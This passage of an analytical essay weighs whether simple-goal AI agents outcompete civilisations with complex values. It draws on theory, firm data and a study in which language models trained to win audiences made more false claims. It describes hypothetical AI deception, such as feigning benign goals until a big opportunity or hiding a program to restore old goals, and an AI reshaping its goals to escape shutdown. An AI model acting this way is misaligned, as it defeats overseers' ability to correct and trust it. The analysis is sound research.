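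Predictability can make a large difference even if both partners are equally likely to cheat. Suppose a ten-year deal earns the civilisation \$10 million a year, a betrayal costs it \$200 million, and a guard who can prevent betrayal costs \$5 million a year. Each possible partner has a 50% chance of betraying the civilisation once in the ten years. Without a guard, the civilisation's expected gain is zero. If the partner is homeostatic and can only be tempted in the one forecast dry year, the civilisation hires the guard for that year and gains \$95 million. If the partner might cheat at any time, the civilisation needs the guard every year and gains \$50 million. A homeostatic agent would therefore get more offers and better terms, and this advantage would compound for as long as it kept trading.

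The maximiser is a somewhat better partner than the argument suggests. An agent that would cheat to gain 0.01% more paperclips would also keep its word to avoid losing 0.02%, so a modest deposit might keep it honest. But a deposit wouldn't help in the most dangerous case, where the maximiser could betray everyone at once and win outright, because nobody would be left to keep the deposit.

Critics object that predictability also helps enemies. If a partner can list the conditions under which a homeostatic agent will break a deal, so can a rival. The rival could break up an alliance by draining the agent's water tank, or by tampering with the gauge so that it falsely reads low. Defenders point out that a rival can also exploit a maximiser wherever it is wrong about the world. But a maximiser always has a reason to look for its own weaknesses, which a homeostatic agent lacks once its needs are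 all met.

Defenders can get round this by giving the agent a drive that responds to forecasts. If it predicts that its water will run low next year, it acts now. Critics call such an agent a maximiser in disguise, because it can always make itself a little safer. Defenders reply that it stops when it is safe enough. An agent satisfied with a 1% annual risk of running dry will build a second tank and then stop. One that accepts only a one-in-a-trillion risk may behave much like a maximiser, and its neighbours should probably treat it like one.

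Another objection is that maximisers can imitate homeostatic agents. Defenders say this would take a lot of extra work, because the imitator would have to decide which drives to fake and constantly consider whether to drop the act. But it could behave like everyone else on ordinary days and reconsider only when a rare, big opportunity comes up. Its partners would then learn little from years of good behaviour. Defenders answer that training rarely rewards plans for such rare occasions, so an AI may never become good at making them. This is reassuring only if the skills it learns on other tasks don't transfer to this kind of planning.

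In this argument, a partner is safe if it can have enough, whether its goal is simple or complex. A thermostat has a very simple goal, and it switches off once the room reaches the set temperature. A maximiser can have a goal as complicated as human happiness and still push aside everything the goal leaves out. People who devote their lives to getting rich or winning a war behave somewhat like this. Complex values may help in a different way, because they can include a dislike of breaking promises. Heifetz and colleagues mention the economist Robert Frank's argument that emotions can be useful as commitments. Someone who would visibly feel terrible about cheating can make deals that a purely calculating person can't.

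### Threats that only some agents can make

Visible stubbornness can help an agent as much as visible honesty. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree how to split \$100, or both get nothing. If one would obviously hate to get less than \$80, the other will probably settle for \$20. If both are like this, neither gets anything. Winning one such negotiation brings a one-off gain, and even if the two agents divided all their new wealth this way every year, the ratio between their fortunes would level off at 4:1.

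The threats of destruction that worry Christiano could do more damage, but they have to be credible. Suppose the paperclip agent, which doesn't need clean water, threatens to poison the civilisation's rivers unless it gets a mine. If the civilisation refuses, poisoning the rivers won't get the agent the mine and will use up resources that could have gone into paperclips. An agent that wanted only paperclips would therefore have no reason to carry out the threat, unless it needed others to take its threats seriously. But the civilisation may not be sure of this. If it would lose 10 units of value by giving up the mine and 50 if the rivers were poisoned, it does better to give in whenever it thinks the chance of poisoning after a refusal is above 20%.

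Human values have their own advantage in making threats. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whom Miller and colleagues quote, suggested that an AI could make its threats credible by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and revealing it to its opponents. Many people already have that desire and will accept large losses to punish someone who has wronged them. Threats may be least credible from consistently kind agents, who would hate to hurt anybody, and from single-minded agents, who would consider it a waste.

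An agent can also defend itself by visibly committing never to give in to blackmail, since a blackmailer then has nothing to gain. But blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how a demand for \$80 of the \$100 differs from a demand for \$50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays \$3.95. The rule must be narrow enough to let the agent buy coffee but broad enough to avoid loopholes. Writing such a rule takes the kind of judgement about fairness that the civilisation has practised for centuries and that the paperclip agent would have to learn as a means to an end.

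A simple goal can also make an agent vulnerable to absurd threats. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy $10^{15}$ paperclips unless the agent hands over 100, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real. Its expected loss from refusing is 1,000 paperclips, so if it values every paperclip equally, it hands over the 100. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Some complex values have the same problem, such as those of someone who thinks a trillion deaths are a trillion times as bad as one. But the paperclip agent has no other concerns to weigh against the threat, and anyone who knows its goal can make the threat large enough to work.

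### Competition that rewrites goals

If others reward some goals and punish others, an AI that can edit its own goal has a reason to do so. Miller and colleagues argue that this will happen mainly when the AI expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly see. Their example is a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to turn it off. The programmers know that if it promised to look after them, it would break the promise once it was safe, so it actually changes its goal, giving half the weight to what they want. Later it gives a third each to paperclips, its programmers and humanity in general.

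Changing its goal can easily lead the AI to make more paperclips. If it has a 10% chance of surviving with its original goal and a 90% chance with the new one, and the new goal would have it use a third of its resources for paperclips instead of all of them, changing triples the number of paperclips it can expect. Bostrom's argument that agents usually have reason to preserve their goals fails here, because the AI serves its old goal better by replacing it. An AI would not have this reason to change if it were strong enough to ignore everyone else, or if nobody could see its goal.

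Being able to change goals makes promises harder to trust. An AI that has cheated can give itself a dislike of cheating and start again, so it has less reason to protect its reputation, and others know this. If AIs can visibly make themselves honest, those that don't will look suspicious.

Miller and colleagues take the argument further for what they call hyper-competitive environments, where many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, slightly less competitive ones die, and the AIs don't coordinate to limit the competition. Let $p$ be the share of its goal that an AI devotes to influencing others, for instance by really caring about keeping agreements with them. The rest, $1-p$, goes to whatever it originally wanted. If a higher $p$ brings in more resources, an AI that keeps half of its old goal will lose to one that keeps 40%, which will lose to one that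 keeps 30%, and $p$ approaches 1. The survivors may all end up with nearly the same goal, whether they started out with paperclips or with human values.

These conditions are extreme, since a growth gap of one percentage point takes centuries to marginalise a competitor, and few competitors fail because they are slightly worse than their neighbours. The AIs might also agree on a maximum value for $p$, although an AI could break the agreement by secretly showing one neighbour a more accommodating goal.

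Even under these conditions, the AIs don't all have to converge. Suppose pairs of AIs compete for 10 units of resources. An aggressive AI takes all 10 from a passive one, two passive ones get 5 each, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 10 each on average. When a third of the population is aggressive, both types gain about 3.3 per contest, and neither spreads at the other's expense. Miller and colleagues describe this kind of mixture as an exception to their prediction.

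Changing goals is also dangerous for the agent that does it. In one cautionary tale, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts both goals. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their new, mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser has reversed its original goal in two steps, each of which looked like an improvement at the time.

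The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by adding a clause that forbade any further change bad for paperclips. But the more firmly an agent protects its old goal, the less its new allies can rely on the new one. They would also have to consider whether it had hidden a program to restore the old goal later. The civilisation has a similar problem when it signs a treaty that its citizens can later repeal. Its partners will trust the treaty more if repeal is difficult, but it will then be harder for the citizens to correct a mistake.

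## Agents that want growth for its own sake

The paperclip agent and the civilisation can make deals because each wants something left over at the end, either metal for paperclips or somewhere to live. Some agents might not want anything left over. In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith describes locust-like value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Almost every other agent gathers resources for some other purpose and eventually has to stop competing to spend them, but a locust-like agent never has to stop because competing already gets it what it wants.

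### Burning a galaxy to go 1% faster

In Carlsmith's example, locusts arrive in a new galaxy and burn it as fast as they can so that they can travel 1% faster to the next one. A utilitarian wouldn't want to do this, and neither would a paperclip maximiser, which wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. If burning galaxies does make an agent faster, the strategy-stealing assumption fails, because other agents can't copy the locusts without destroying what they were competing for.

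A 1% difference in speed can decide almost everything. Suppose a locust and the paperclip agent leave at the same time from stars ten light years apart, and the locust travels 1% faster. The only places the paperclip agent reaches first lie within a sphere about 1,000 light years across. The locust surrounds that sphere and takes the rest of the reachable universe, which extends for billions of light years. More generally, if the two start a distance $D$ apart and the faster one's speed is $1+\varepsilon$ times the slower one's, the slower one's territory extends no further from its home than

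$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon}$$

Carlsmith knows people who are optimistic because they expect everyone to end up at the same maximum speed. If the paperclip agent travels at 99.9% of the speed of light, a locust can indeed be at most about 0.1% faster. But with the same starting points, even a 0.1% advantage would confine the paperclip agent to within 10,000 light years of its home. To keep the locust from surrounding it before both run out of reachable galaxies, the paperclip agent would have to match the locust's speed to within about one part in a billion.

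The paperclip agent can copy some of what the locust does. It would burn one galaxy to save two others from a rival. It could even burn everything it passes until it nears the edge of the reachable universe, then stop because there is nowhere further to race to. If it stopped nine-tenths of the way out, it would still have about 27% of its galaxies to turn into paperclips, because the outermost tenth of a sphere's radius contains 27% of its volume. The civilisation could do the same and build its hospitals there. The locust keeps an advantage only when burning a galaxy destroys more than it wins, because no agent that wants to use the resources would copy it then.

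The locust has this advantage because it wants growth for its own sake, not because its goal is simple. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is about as short as "grow as fast as possible", but it gives an agent no reason to burn a galaxy at a loss. An elaborate religion with different rites for every kind of star would give its followers the same advantage if it made expansion their highest duty.

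Complex values are a tiny burden by comparison. Suppose instructions to build hospitals after the race slow a probe by one part in a trillion. After a ten-billion-year journey, it would arrive less than four days late. In an endless universe even that slowdown would eventually matter, because $D/\varepsilon$ is finite, but here $D/\varepsilon$ is hundreds of times the distance anyone can reach.

Carlsmith admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he chose the values most likely to break the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is very demanding if it has to hold against every possible set of values, and the process that produces real competitors may never produce a locust. He also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and a locust might similarly do well in open space but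 badly among suspicious neighbours.

### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Agents can also waste resources on speed when none of them wants to. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading through space. They send probes, called seeds, towards stars and other places with resources, called oases. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. The first seed to land keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights over places that nobody has reached.

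At the front of the wave, where every oasis is still empty, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C \cdot A}$$

$R(s)$ is the amount of resources a colony has available for seeds after growing for $s$ years, $C$ is the amount needed to make each seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. If one seed in 100 survives, a colony that waits until it can make 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies. In another lineage, each colony launches as soon as it can make slightly more than 100 seeds, and so founds just over one. If a colony's resources double every year, the lineage that launches earlier saves about 3.3 years at each stop. After 1,000 stops it is more than 3,000 years ahead, and others have already taken the oases in front of the lineage that waited.

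Hanson concludes that the colonists at the front will be those who travel at the highest average speed that still lets them replace themselves. Each colony there grows enormously and launches a great many seeds, but on average only one seed founds a new colony. Colonists also devote many resources to making seeds tougher. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger per mile raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving the danger again raises it to one in a thousand.

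In this model, colonists waste resources by leaving them unused as well as by burning them. Those who fall behind leave quickly to catch up, and huge resources remain in much of the territory behind the front. Hanson suggests that a wave of this kind could already have passed through our region of space without leaving obvious signs. He also finds two cases in which colonists selected for speed don't leave home until economic growth there has slowed. The civilisation might therefore be able to do some of its reflecting while its economy is still growing fast without losing the race.

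Agents who want to use what they gather would all gain by ending this race. Suppose the civilisation and the paperclip agent compete for 100 galaxies, burn 60 for speed and keep 20 each. If both agreed to travel slowly, they could keep 50 each. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding this loss, because everyone wants an agreement and better technology may make commitments easier to trust.

Now suppose the civilisation makes the same offer to a locust. The locust has no use for 50 intact galaxies, and travelling slowly would give it less of what it wants. It can't agree to smaller arsenals either, if building weapons is a way it likes to consume resources. The civilisation would also gain nothing by holding back in the hope that the locust will do the same. Carlsmith compares this to cooperating with a leopard.

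The locust might still agree on a border with the civilisation. If fighting would slow the locust's growth more than the conquered territory would speed it up, both would gain by expanding in opposite directions. But the agreement would only limit where the locust burns galaxies, and the locust would have a reason to break it as soon as conquest became easy.

Agents who do want to slow down would also have trouble enforcing an agreement, because probes travelling at close to the speed of light are hard to police. They would probably have to agree before launch and build the terms into the probes. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the kinds of colonists who fill the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Animals coordinate within bodies and tribes but hardly at all on larger scales, which is why biologists can use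 selection to predict their behaviour.

Selection also needs many generations, and there may not be many. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they make short journeys, whereas colonists who travel a long way in one jump go through few. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If hasty colonists leave 10% more successors per generation than others do, their relative numbers grow by a factor of only 1.21 in two generations, but by about 10<sup>41</sup> in 1,000. Having few generations would make colonists less likely to evolve into locusts on the way, but it wouldn't help if somebody had launched locusts to begin with.

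### Where selection might end

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that unchecked evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while eliminating every kind of being we care about. He argued that in some circumstances only a worldwide policy could prevent this, by changing which forms of life do well.

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, says that selection has so far given humans a jumble of habits and desires that they barely understand. He expects a simpler, more abstract goal to guide behaviour better in varied and changing conditions, so he predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they just want more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

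Hanson thinks selection favours those who leave more descendants, among machines as well as animals, and under almost any form of government. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing it. If mobs punished anyone who broke their rules, it would favour those who pleased the mobs. It doesn't favour generosity that leaves people with fewer descendants than their rivals. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own lineage improves the world now, but Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off if there are fewer such people later.

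This is a direct argument that a simple goal will replace complex values. It depends partly on simplicity, because an abstract goal is easy to apply to new situations. But the paperclip goal is just as easy to apply, and that wouldn't make selection favour it. The argument also requires descendants to understand their circumstances very well. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, agents with limited judgement left more descendants if they also liked food for its own sake.

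The future descendants Hanson describes would be easier to deal with than locusts. A lineage that wants as many descendants as possible over the long run needs somewhere for them to live, so it has as much reason as the paperclip agent to avoid burning galaxies needlessly. Two such lineages could agree to slow down. They might lose their territory to a lineage that cared only about speed, but for the same reason the civilisation would.

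As Carlsmith describes it, the British philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism is already moving towards agents that value power for its own sake. Land is also drawn to the idea of a "will to think", an intelligence that must go on thinking. Carlsmith finds this interesting because an intelligence that seeks more intelligence resembles a locust, yet many people would consider the growth of knowledge good in itself. He wonders whether intelligence and goals are as independent as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims.

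Christiano's argument about planning supports the opposite conclusion. If agents that plan well expand just as fast without wanting expansion for its own sake, selection would not favour agents that do want it. The civilisation's probes could compete as hard as any others for ten billion years and still build hospitals at the end.

Hanson would answer that the civilisation's share will start to shrink once it builds hospitals. Whether he is right depends on what others can still take by then. If every galaxy has an owner who can defend it with few resources, a lineage that keeps reproducing can fill only its own galaxy, and the civilisation can spend as much as it likes on hospitals. If owners have to keep fighting for their territory, spending on hospitals weakens them for as long as the fighting lasts. Even in a secure galaxy, the civilisation would have to keep its own machines and citizens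 from competing in the same way.

Part of this disagreement may come from people meaning different things by "values". One commenter on Carlsmith's talk distinguished the strategies by which something survives and spreads, such as an animal's instincts, from goals that may have nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. Selection acts directly on strategies, and affects goals only to the extent that different goals lead to different strategies. Christiano claims that good planners with different goals will mostly use the same strategies until the competition is over.

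### Attack and defence in space

In the discussion of the talk, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that Carlsmith was too worried about locusts. He sees perhaps an 80% chance that defence is mostly dominant in space, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them. He therefore estimates that letting locusts do as they please would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

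Defence may be easier than attack because an attacker has to move a great deal of material across light years to reach a settled star, while its inhabitants can prepare using a small part of their resources. If attacking takes 100 times the resources of defending, a civilisation can use 1% of a galaxy's resources to hold off a locust, an agent that wants only to grow, that attacks with a whole galaxy's. If attack and defence take the same resources, the civilisation has to use a whole galaxy's too, which leaves nothing for the other things it values. An agent that wants only paperclips would need just as much to defend them.

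The most efficient structures in space might also be the hardest to defend. One example from the discussion of the talk is enormous structures that can't move quickly enough to dodge incoming fire. An owner would have to choose between building them and being safe. Attackers might also be able to make stars explode or set off other chain reactions that destroy far more resources than starting them requires.

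Greenblatt treats vacuum decay separately because it doesn't win anyone resources, and he puts the chance that agents in our universe could cause it at around 40%. Another commenter suggested that it could still benefit an agent in a hurry, of which a locust would be the most extreme case. If such an agent started the decay inside its own territory, the outer parts would last only a short time and be worth little to rivals with slow plans, so those rivals might not fight for them.

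The 20% figure looks like the chance that attack is dominant multiplied by a nearly total loss. It leaves out territory that locusts reach first when defence is dominant. If they reached a tenth of the galaxies first, the expected loss would be about 28%. If their burning really made them faster, they could reach far more than a tenth, and strong defences would then protect the locusts' territory too. Both numbers are informed guesses at best. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on space warfare, but he is surprised at how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

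A similar dispute concerns conflict among ordinary colonists. In *Nautilus*, Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonising space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely, even if there are no aliens. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of everyone fighting everyone is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future.

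### Limiting competition

If nobody can bargain with locusts, the remaining option is to stop anyone from creating them, or to stop them from growing strong enough to win. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this, perhaps through limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technology or military power. He finds these limits frightening, and compares them to the mythical Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He came to regret the word "locust", since it makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximiser" instead.

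A government that tried to limit competition would need great foresight and would have to act at many levels. It might ban locusts in space but find its own ministries competing for budgets and starting to value growth for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks agents face gradual pressure in that direction whenever they start to value useful things for their own sake. A member of his audience pointed out that no full locusts exist now and that the first will probably be partial. A government would therefore have to decide how much love of growth was too much, perhaps in a company that also made good medicines.

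Hanson agrees that the only way out is to stop evolution or drastically slow it. That would take a strong government for the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had kept competing. He also fears that a civilisation clinging to its old values in a changing universe would slowly rot, and he doesn't think the attempt is worth it. Carlsmith accepts that a civilisation that limited its growth would lose to a fully grown rival from elsewhere, but he guesses that life is so rare that there may be no such rival within reach.

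People who favour more control usually imagine a version they would like, but they may get a worse one. Carlsmith mentions the dangers of totalitarian rule, stagnation, uniformity, and guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. Greenblatt's estimate gives a rough limit on how much of this risk is worth taking. If locusts would destroy 20% of the future's value, a world government that removed them entirely but had a 25% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, with nearly everything of value lost, would make things worse. Greenblatt does support serious precautions if defence turns out to be weak, or while people don't know whether it is.

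An audience member suggested a narrower policy to Carlsmith, which would ban only locusts and let all other agents compete freely. Carlsmith thought this would help if locusts were the only serious exception to the strategy-stealing assumption. But people would have to check the other exceptions one by one. Another commenter argued that even a universe with strong defences would need competent government from the start, because nobody could later invade a distant star system to end a cruel regime there. The commenter feared tyranny but thought it might arise by default if people didn't design something better.

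### What a world of locusts might contain

The case for strict limits is weaker if a world of locusts would still contain much of value. Successful locusts would probably be very intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. An audience member suggested, however, that they might just release a mindless blight in each galaxy. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, which Carlsmith considers an open question, a locust world would contain a lot of it. He is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty, and remarks that missiles aren't very beautiful. Locusts would still cooperate where it was useful, but they probably wouldn't be kind to the weak.

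A locust world might also be less monotonous than a universe full of paperclips, because it could have many kinds of agents constantly adapting to one another. Carlsmith compares it to nature, which some people find wonderful and others find horrifying because of the suffering in it. He thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it. One reader of the talk had more sympathy for locusts and was unconvinced that all value would disappear unless people preserved human values forever.

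MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, consider whether a future can be good if nobody is trying to make it so. Agents with almost any goal will acquire knowledge and build impressive machines, and these may be good in themselves. But people who want something only as a means tend to produce less of it. Someone who loves owning books will collect far more of them than someone who just wants to be well read. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such a future might be very good in absolute terms and still fall far short of what was possible. An agent that wants growth for its own sake, for example, would probably learn everything that helped it spread faster but very little history.

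### Convergence and bargaining

Nobody would need to restrain agents that want growth for its own sake if they could come to want something better. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most agents will converge on the right values and act on them, even with the help of superintelligent advisers. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people who learn them don't care. If there are none, different people have little reason to reach the same values after long reflection. People agree today partly because they haven't reflected much, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

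MacAskill and Moorhouse also think agents may never deliberately choose what the future will be like. Evolutionary forces could determine what happens even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. The coin market suggests that patient values may gain ground, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that lasting decisions may be made before patient values have had time to do so.

They have more hope for bargaining. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Bargaining works much less well between agents who value every additional galaxy as much as the last. Any galaxy that one side gets is lost to the other, unless they can find a use for it that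 satisfies both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such insatiable goals to become more common as people get richer, and many of these goals won't be altruistic. Some people may want ever more shrines to themselves, or a bigger art installation than a rival's. As a rough guess, if one person in 1,000 is altruistic when the bargaining starts, altruists will make up about one in 100 of those with insatiable goals. They would then have little to bargain with at the start, and could lose some of that to rivals who make threats.

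A civilisation that would be satisfied with one galaxy might be able to bargain with locusts. It could offer to give up its claim to all the others in return for being left alone, and the locusts would accept if going round one galaxy was quicker than conquering it. The paperclip agent couldn't make the same deal without giving up nearly all the paperclips it could ever make. The civilisation would still have to be able to defend its galaxy for as long as it wanted to live there, since the locusts might come back once they had used up everything else.

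## What competition among firms and AI agents shows

Companies with narrower and broader aims compete for customers every day. Researchers have also begun to make AI systems compete in simulated markets, and the companies that build these systems have had to decide how much growth to give up for safety. None of these competitors has a goal as narrow as making paperclips, and none of the contests has lasted long. But they show whether some of the mechanisms work outside theoretical models, which is useful because nobody can observe a paperclip agent competing with a civilisation for galaxies.

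### One measure of success or several

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, first published in 2001, the economist Michael Jensen argued that a company should have a single objective. He criticised stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone with an interest in the company, including workers, customers and neighbours as well as owners. Suppose a manager can build a factory in one of two towns. The first site would earn \$10 million and create 100 jobs, and the second would earn \$8 million and create 200. A manager told to maximise both profit and jobs can't tell which to choose. Jensen thought that such instructions leave managers "with no way to make reasoned decisions".

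Jensen's own proposal, enlightened value maximisation, lets a company look after its stakeholders but settles every trade-off in favour of whatever most increases the firm's long-run value. This gives the manager an answer, but so would putting a dollar value on each job. At \$10,000 a job, the first site is worth \$11 million and the second \$10 million. At \$30,000 a job, the first is worth \$13 million and the second \$14 million. Jensen's objection therefore applies only when a company has several aims and no weights for them.

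But agreeing on the weights is harder than writing them down, and a company that leaves them vague gives its managers an excuse for almost any decision. A manager who chose the second town because her brother lives there could say she chose it for the jobs.

People who favour broader aims reply that a company may earn less if everyone knows it cares only about profit. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* that employees are more loyal if they trust the company to keep them on even when layoffs would raise its profits. Jensen could answer that loyalty adds to long-run value, so a far-sighted profit maximiser would keep its promises too. But it would have to persuade employees of that, when they know it would break a promise if doing so became profitable enough, while an owner who really cares about them wouldn't have to.

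Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, tested the case for a single objective using data on French manufacturers' objectives and results. Firms did better on a measure when they made it an objective, but worse on it the more other objectives they had. This was true of most objectives, and of both simple and complex organisations. Having several objectives also benefited firms by making them deal with the trade-offs between those objectives.

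This supports Jensen only in part. If a firm with one objective improves its score by 10 points, and a firm with three improves each score by 5, the second firm has improved less on any one measure but more in total. Which firm grows faster depends on which measures bring in resources. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a firm may add objectives because it is already struggling. Obloj and Sengul give lower costs, higher revenue and better margins as typical objectives, and a firm that pursues all three is no closer to having human values than a firm that pursues one.

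The loss from having many goals also depends on how a firm organises its work, according to *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, where Sengul teaches. It advises firms to keep social and commercial work together when one activity serves both, and to set up specialised units when the two need different skills. A bakery that trains unemployed people by having them bake bread would keep the two together, while a bank that also runs a museum would separate them. The civilisation could follow the same advice. Separation helped Dulberg and colleagues' simulated animal, which did better with a separate learner for each need.

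### Companies without profit-seeking owners

Some well-known companies have survived competition under owners that put something else ahead of profit. Industrial foundations, which are non-profit institutions whose most important purpose is to preserve a business, own all or part of Bosch, Carlsberg and Ikea. Nobody owns a foundation, so nobody can demand bigger dividends from it or sell the company for a quick gain.

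Foundation-owned companies seem to do about as well as others. *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Block, Jarchow and colleagues, 2020) reports that most earlier studies found no significant difference, though some found that foundation-owned firms did better. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the US, concludes that this form of ownership is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which is not guaranteed.

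The most detailed evidence on survival comes from Denmark, where Thomsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt. Owners' capital funded 52% of their assets, compared with 42% elsewhere, and the gap was 11 percentage points after adjusting for size, profitability and industry. Dutta and Radner's model predicts this lower reliance on debt for firms that put survival ahead of profit.

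In any given year, the odds that a foundation-owned company would close or disappear in a merger were about 36% lower than for other companies, after similar adjustments. But when Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies only with family firms, the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage may therefore come from having a patient owner of any kind, and patience is also an advantage in the coin market.

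Among foundation-owned companies, 30% survive for more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Part of this difference arises because founders usually give a foundation a company that already exists. Suppose 20% of all companies reach the age of 20, and half of those reach 40, so that 10% of all companies reach 40. If founders hand over only 20-year-old companies, 50% of the foundation-owned companies will reach 40 even if the foundations do nothing to help them. Selection could therefore produce a gap even larger than the observed one. The foundation-owned companies were also much bigger, with 817 employees on average compared with 38, and bigger companies are less likely to fail.

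These foundations may not have complex values, either. "Keep the company going" is a short goal that is easy to check. Founders write it into a charter, and in Germany a foundation's purpose is almost impossible to change later. The foundations that most resemble the civilisation are the charitable ones, which spend their income on social, cultural, ecological or scientific projects. Block and colleagues found that companies owned by charitable foundations had lower accounting performance than those owned by family foundations, which exist mainly to support the founder's relatives.

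Block and colleagues blame poor supervision rather than the charitable goal. They think some people who run charitable foundations lack the business knowledge or motivation to supervise a company, while relatives of the founder often have both. Charitable foundations could reduce this handicap by hiring better supervisors. The comparison also has a selection problem, because a founder may choose a charity when there is no capable heir, and in that case the family may already have been running the company badly.

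Patient owners aren't necessarily lenient. In the Danish data, a year of losses led more managers to leave in foundation-owned companies than in family firms, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss their own members.

None of this shows that foundation-owned companies gain market share. They rely heavily on their own profits for investment, because selling shares to outsiders would dilute the foundation's control. A rival that raises money from investors may therefore grow faster and end up with most of the market, even if the foundation-owned company outlives it.

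### Training models to win customers and votes

Companies differ in so many ways that the effect of their goals is hard to isolate. With AI systems, a researcher can train copies of one model to win, then compare their behaviour with the original's. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. They had instructions to stay truthful.

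El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 members of the public with different personalities, who each explained their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new cases per task and used GPT-4o to check for dishonest or harmful content.

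The results for text feedback were as follows. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
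| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False or misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

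Some widely quoted figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Some of the changes are also small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it found 18 misleading pitches once and 26 twice, so the increase is smaller than the variation between checks. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much too large for such variation to explain.

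The models may have won more contests mostly because they learned to write better, with some dishonesty picked up along the way because nothing in the training penalised it. After training, Llama misdescribed the product in 2.6% of its pitches. Even if every one of those pitches won a contest that an honest pitch would have lost, they would account for less than half of Llama's 5.9-point gain, unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches. On social media, Llama won more often while becoming more accurate.

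If that is right, a company could remove the false claims and keep most of the gain. Checking would cost money, but much less than the company would lose by giving up lying if lying were the only way to win. El and Zou suggest checking for bad behaviour during training, but warn that no set of checks will catch everything. Measuring how much the lies helped would require training one model to win and another to win without making false claims, then having the two compete.

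The audience was a language model, whose preferences might differ from people's. El and Zou tested this only for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they couldn't find out that a watch case wasn't silicone and then return it, complain or warn their friends. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may recognise false claims and penalise them.

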